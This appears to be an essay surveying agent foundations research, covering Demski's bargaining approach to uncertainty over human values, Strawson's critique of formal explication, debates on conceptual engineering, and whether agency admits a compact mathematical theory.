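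Demski proposes treating the choice of policy as a bargain between the hypotheses. The fallback is the policy of an agent that updates on what it sees. The AI chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over this fallback. In the example, the fallback gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Always making rainbows would give them 0 and 200, so the bargaining rules it out. Neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses, so the AI makes what people value. If each world were better suited to making what the other hypothesis favours, both could gain by trading.

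Unlike Garrabrant's theory, this one is compatible with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Any Pareto-optimal policy maximises expected utility for some set of initial probabilities, so the bargaining in effect replaces the AI's honest probabilities with fairer ones. In the example, these give puppies a probability of 10/19 instead of 1/2. All four policies then have the same expected utility, about 94.7, so making what people value is tied for best.

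A commenter thought that always making rainbows was right in the second case, since rainbows take fewer resources and it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is real. Demski replied that this would be an avoidable disaster if people really value puppies. They seem to disagree about what the probabilities mean. If the probabilities describe how much people care about each thing, the commenter is right. If they describe ignorance about what people truly value, it makes more sense to guarantee some value under each hypothesis, though this somewhat lowers expected utility by the AI's own estimate.

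The proposal fails when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite utilities. Any gain under one is a loss under the other, so if neither may lose, neither can gain, and the product is always zero. The AI is then indifferent between the fallback and a policy that is better under every other hypothesis. If the AI considers every possible utility function, each one has an opposite, so no policy improves on the fallback for all of them. Demski suggests bargaining only within a coalition that very probably includes people's true values, but does not specify how to choose it.

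In the counterfactual mugging, the outcome of bargaining depends on the fallback and on what counts as a party. The self who sees heads and the self who sees tails can be treated as separate parties, each caring only about their own money. If the fallback is not paying, the tails self refuses because paying would lose it $100. If the fallback is having no money, as in Kelly betting, and the person starts with $1,000, the person pays because the product is 11,000 × 900 for paying and only 1,000 × 1,000 for refusing. If both selves belong to one party, that party takes the ordinary expectation over the coin and also pays.

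## Whether the formal version answers the original question

Someone who asks what a fair choice is may feel that a formula for multiplying gains, however well defined, answers a different question. Critics have raised this objection to formal methods in general. They have also questioned whether the theorems' assumptions are sound, whether agency has a compact theory at all, and whether anyone could ever tell if the research had failed.

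### Changing the subject

P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap's explication in 1963. He argued that an exact scientific concept doesn't help someone puzzled by an everyday one, just as a physiology textbook doesn't help someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

People often quote this remark without the argument behind it, which Pinder (2018) sets out in detail in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*. For Strawson, a philosophical problem typically begins when reflecting on familiar concepts leads us, by steps that seem sound, to a conclusion we can't accept. To solve it, we have to find the mistake and explain why it didn't look like one.

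Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and we have no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so the plate seems to be neither. If we talk about high and low temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer can show that Jessica or Luke is mistaken. But we still don't know whether either of them was mistaken about warmth, or why the original argument seemed sound.

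A new concept that stays very close to the old one might avoid this problem, but Strawson thought it would add little. Before we could apply it to the puzzle, we would have to explain in ordinary words how the two concepts resemble each other and differ, and he thought this explanation would provide most of the solution.

Carnap replied by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred purposes, and an exact concept to a microtome, which cuts very thin slices. He argued that a bacteriologist who uses a microtome is not evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher found this inadequate because Strawson's questioner, unlike the bacteriologist, wants to know how to use the pocketknife. De Benedetto (2023) draws a more useful point from Carnap's reply, that the exactness of a concept is relative to a task.

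Maher argues that an exact concept can help us reason about the old one if we keep both. Suppose we want to know whether seeing a black raven supports the law that all ravens are black. An exact definition of support makes us specify what else we know, which the question left out. Maher proved that, by his definition and with no background evidence, an instance of a law does not always support the law. We can then translate the proof back into ordinary terms and see whether it still seems sound. Pinder considers this a good answer to the claim that exact concepts play only a minor part, since without the exact concept there would be no proof to translate. Strawson's complaint about replacing concepts doesn't apply either, because we still use the old concept.

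This kind of argument depends on how closely the two concepts match, and Jonah Schupbach has shown that experiments can measure this. He told people what mix of black and white balls each of two urns contained, then drew balls from one of the urns without saying which. After each draw, they judged how well each urn would explain the results so far. He compared their answers with several formulas for how well a hypothesis h explains evidence e. The formula that came closest on average was

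(P(h|e) − P(h|not e)) / (P(h|e) + P(h|not e)).

For example, if h has a probability of 0.6 given the evidence and 0.2 without it, the score is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. One could test Garrabrant's definition of "before" similarly, by asking people to put events in order. The definition would probably match their answers well for chains of causes and poorly for a letter and its photocopy, which it treats as a single variable.

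Pinder concludes that whether an exact concept changes the subject depends on what we wanted to know. After astronomers discovered Eris, which is more massive than Pluto, they defined "planet" in a way that excludes both. They wanted a consistent classification of objects in space and weren't trying to explain how people ordinarily think about planets, so Strawson's objection doesn't apply to them.

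Some work in agent foundations is similar, but many of the field's starting points are puzzles of the kind Strawson had in mind. A good answer to these has to explain why we were puzzled. Garrabrant's account of the Go player partly does this, by tracing the apparent loop to our treating a correct forecast and the full result as the same thing. But treating a letter and its photocopy as one variable doesn't explain why we think the letter came first.

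### How philosophers now divide

Philosophers who deliberately revise concepts, a practice called conceptual engineering, still face Strawson's objection that changing the subject can leave the original question unanswered. People who use the old and new concepts may also misunderstand each other.

In *‘You’re changing the subject’*, Belleri examines three defences against this charge. Herman Cappelen holds that people can discuss the same topic even if their words differ somewhat in meaning, as when one person calls Charles old for a golf player and another calls him old for a king. Other philosophers hold that the subject stays the same as long as the concept keeps its function. Sarah Sawyer holds that the subject stays the same as long as the concept refers to the same thing, however much our beliefs about it change.

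Belleri argues that all three defences fail for the same reason. Someone who revises the concept of marriage can say its function has always been to classify unions in which people take on certain commitments. A critic can reply that the older concept classified such unions within a patriarchal society, and that this function has changed. Both descriptions are legitimate, so neither side can win the argument. She therefore thinks we can dismiss the objection in its current forms but should still take its practical warnings seriously.

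In *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) defend a context-sensitive account of what it takes to stay on the same topic. *Verbal disputes and topic continuity* (2020) accepts that conceptual engineers change the topic and proposes that their main goal should be to change topics for the better, even at the risk of disputes that are only about words.

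This last view seems the most practical for agent foundations. Garrabrant's theory implies that a computer's output can come before its input, which sounds false to anyone who takes "before" in its ordinary sense. A separate term, such as "structural time" in the 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, makes it easier to see that the two sides may disagree only about the word.

### Models that seem to fit

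A definition that handles a few examples well can discourage people from looking for cases where it fails. Each new theorem then looks like further evidence for the definition, even though it follows from the same assumptions as the others. This is a particular danger in agent foundations, where researchers often use mathematics to sketch a problem before they have a settled framework, because a rough idea can look more finished in symbols than in words. Physicists and economists also sketch problems this way.

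An exact definition lets other people find its mistakes. A reader of *Condensation*, Demski's review of Eisenstat's paper, noticed a problem with the paper's definition of equivalent models. Adding a variable that never changes produces a model that doesn't count as equivalent to the original, although it contains no extra information. Readers also found the invalid step in Wentworth and Lorell's first proof about stochastic natural latents.

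It is harder to notice when a theory has been tried only on examples that suit it. In his review, Demski recommends working through many more examples of condensation to see whether the best latents are also the ones that seem meaningful. Kirchner ran experiments of this sort and found that the score can favour vague groupings of words over precise ones. Tests on only the artificial data with planted concepts would not have revealed this.

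### Assumptions that remove the difficulty

Theorems about agents usually need simplifying assumptions, which can remove what made the original question hard. A commenter on *Condensation* complained that this happens repeatedly in mathematical theories meant to help make AI safe. In the commenter's view, someone proposes a framework that is too general to make progress on, and even its most general theorems need questionable assumptions, which narrow their scope in ways that are easy to misunderstand. The mathematics then leaves out something very important, such as the amount of computation required. The commenter admitted to being bad at mathematics and wondered whether it was unreasonable to ask for anything better.

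Demski had already conceded the point about computation in the review. He considers condensation one step towards a theory of how people use information, though it might not be enough, and points out that many other models of rationality also ignore limits on computing power.

A theory that ignores these limits can still be useful. The codes Shannon described took far too much computation to use, but his bound on compression gave later researchers a target, and they found practical codes that nearly reach it. This argument is weaker for condensation, because its ideal score sometimes can't be achieved.

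The defence also doesn't work when the question is about the limits themselves. Emmy is smaller than the world she is trying to understand, so a theory that gives her unlimited computing power leaves out her problem. Logical induction does better because its standard for good probabilities accounts for limits on computing power.

A theorem at least needs explicit assumptions, which later researchers can try to remove. Mayer removed the restriction to finite sets from Garrabrant's fundamental theorem, and Kosoy hopes to remove the assumption that an agent can't make irreversible mistakes. We can reasonably judge these theories partly by whether such work succeeds.

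### Whether agency has a compact theory

*We are confused about agency* compares agency to life. Biologists know some general principles of life, such as evolution, some common features, such as DNA, and some limits set by thermodynamics. But organisms work through many different mechanisms, and no short theory covers them all. If agency is similar, researchers may have to study it mostly through observation and simulation, as ecologists study ecosystems.

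The essayist thinks that maximising expected utility is a good theory of ideal agents, but doesn't expect a very clean theory of agents with limited computing power. Different theories might suit different aspects of agency. Agents also invent theories, so a complete theory of agents might have to keep expanding to include those theories.

One reader challenged the essayist to say which of about twenty things are agents. The essayist counted a dog, an ant swarm and Amazon as agents, but not evolution, and said it is only sometimes useful to think of the United Kingdom as one. On this view, agents are a loose group of things that learn and plan, and a very precise definition may be neither possible nor necessary. Another commenter replied that we lose a lot without rigour, especially in AI safety. A third wanted the clarity of a nuclear engineer, who knows how much energy and radiation a power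 plant will produce and can predict how it might fail.

Some commenters on the essay thought the flaws in current theories suggested that a better one existed, as the flaws in older ideas of space and time did before Einstein. The essayist answered that Einstein's work came from a specific problem about the speed of light, and that most scientific progress outside physics doesn't replace one elegant theory with another. A commenter returned to biology, which would also have looked like a collection of separate facts before Darwin. After Linnaeus classified species, a biologist might have thought the main confusion was over, unable to imagine how much was still missing.

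The same commenter argued that a subject can be complicated and still have a useful theory. A laptop's operating system needs a lot of detail to handle its keyboard, screen and wireless connection, but it follows principles that make it much easier to understand than a huge amount of machine code. This seems right, though it supports a more modest hope than a complete theory of agency.

Only part of the theory of computation, which Altair hopes to imitate, is compact. What a computer is made of doesn't affect which functions are computable. It is messier to define which of these functions a computer can calculate in a reasonable time, and the usual answer, that the time must grow no faster than a polynomial, is partly a claim about our universe. How a particular chip behaves depends on its design and materials. A theory of agency could similarly have a few general theorems and leave most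 questions about particular agents to experiment. But the essayist's own intuitions from computer science are that there should be no elegant and complete theory of agents with limited computing power.

### Whether the research could fail

If one definition of an agent doesn't work, researchers can always try another, so no number of failures proves that the goal is impossible. People who lose hope tend to leave the field without refuting it, and MIRI ended its programme because of doubts about timing.

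A proper refutation would need something like Kant's argument against proofs of God's existence. He claimed that only three kinds of proof are possible and that each fails. A critic of agent foundations would have to list every level of generality at which one could define an agent, and it would be hard to know when the list was complete. Some definitions might apply in any universe, and others only in universes with physics like ours. The critic would then have to show that no definition on the list has enough content to prove what researchers want.

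Particular theories can fail much more clearly. No computable method can meet all the requirements proposed for logical uncertainty, and no perfect condensation exists for three bits in the exclusive-or pattern. In the discussion of *We are confused about agency*, a commenter suggested another test. As the limit on agents' computing power grows, a theory of limited agents should approach the correct theory of unlimited ones, and it is probably wrong if it doesn't. The essayist accepted this condition but pointed out that it doesn't show that a clean theory exists.

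The essay recommends working on narrower questions that matter for AI safety, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. It is easier to tell whether researchers have answered such a question than whether they have understood agency. The essayist thinks it is a mistake to ask what a mind is if you want to understand trust. A commenter objected that a mind can change itself, so we can't rely on any of its properties until we understand minds well enough to know which ones will last. The essayist was only about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong word for what people currently know about agency, and thought that a few researchers, such as Kosoy and Appel, should keep working on the general problem.

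### Who uses the theories

Most known uses of these theories are in further theoretical work. The essayist considers logical induction a reasonably good concept for discussing self-improving agents, but adds that self-improving systems designed from theory tend to be less practical than "hackier" ones from machine learning. Mayer's use of factored sets to find causes is still a toy example.

Condensation has attracted some interest from people who study neural networks. Kirchner's experiments are one example. A May 2026 post on how to tell when two networks are the same also links to Demski's review, as does Arb Research's survey of AI safety in 2025. The experiments are better evidence that the theory can be useful, since a link shows only that someone considered it relevant. The survey lists few agent foundations papers, which suggests that few people are available to test any one theory.

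Some mathematicians expect definitions to become a larger part of their work as AI systems prove more theorems. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of computing, predicted that mathematicians would put more emphasis on choosing research directions and creating definitions. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that theorems and proofs were always a by-product of mathematics, whose real product is human understanding. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls that the hard part of one of his results was finding a framework in which it was easy to express, and that he knew from the start the proof would be straightforward.

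Choosing definitions was the main difficulty in agent foundations even before AI could help with proofs. Lorell's AI-assisted proof about natural latents showed how two definitions are related, but not whether either is a good account of concepts. Faster proofs should still help, because researchers can learn sooner what a definition implies and drop it if it gets clear cases wrong.
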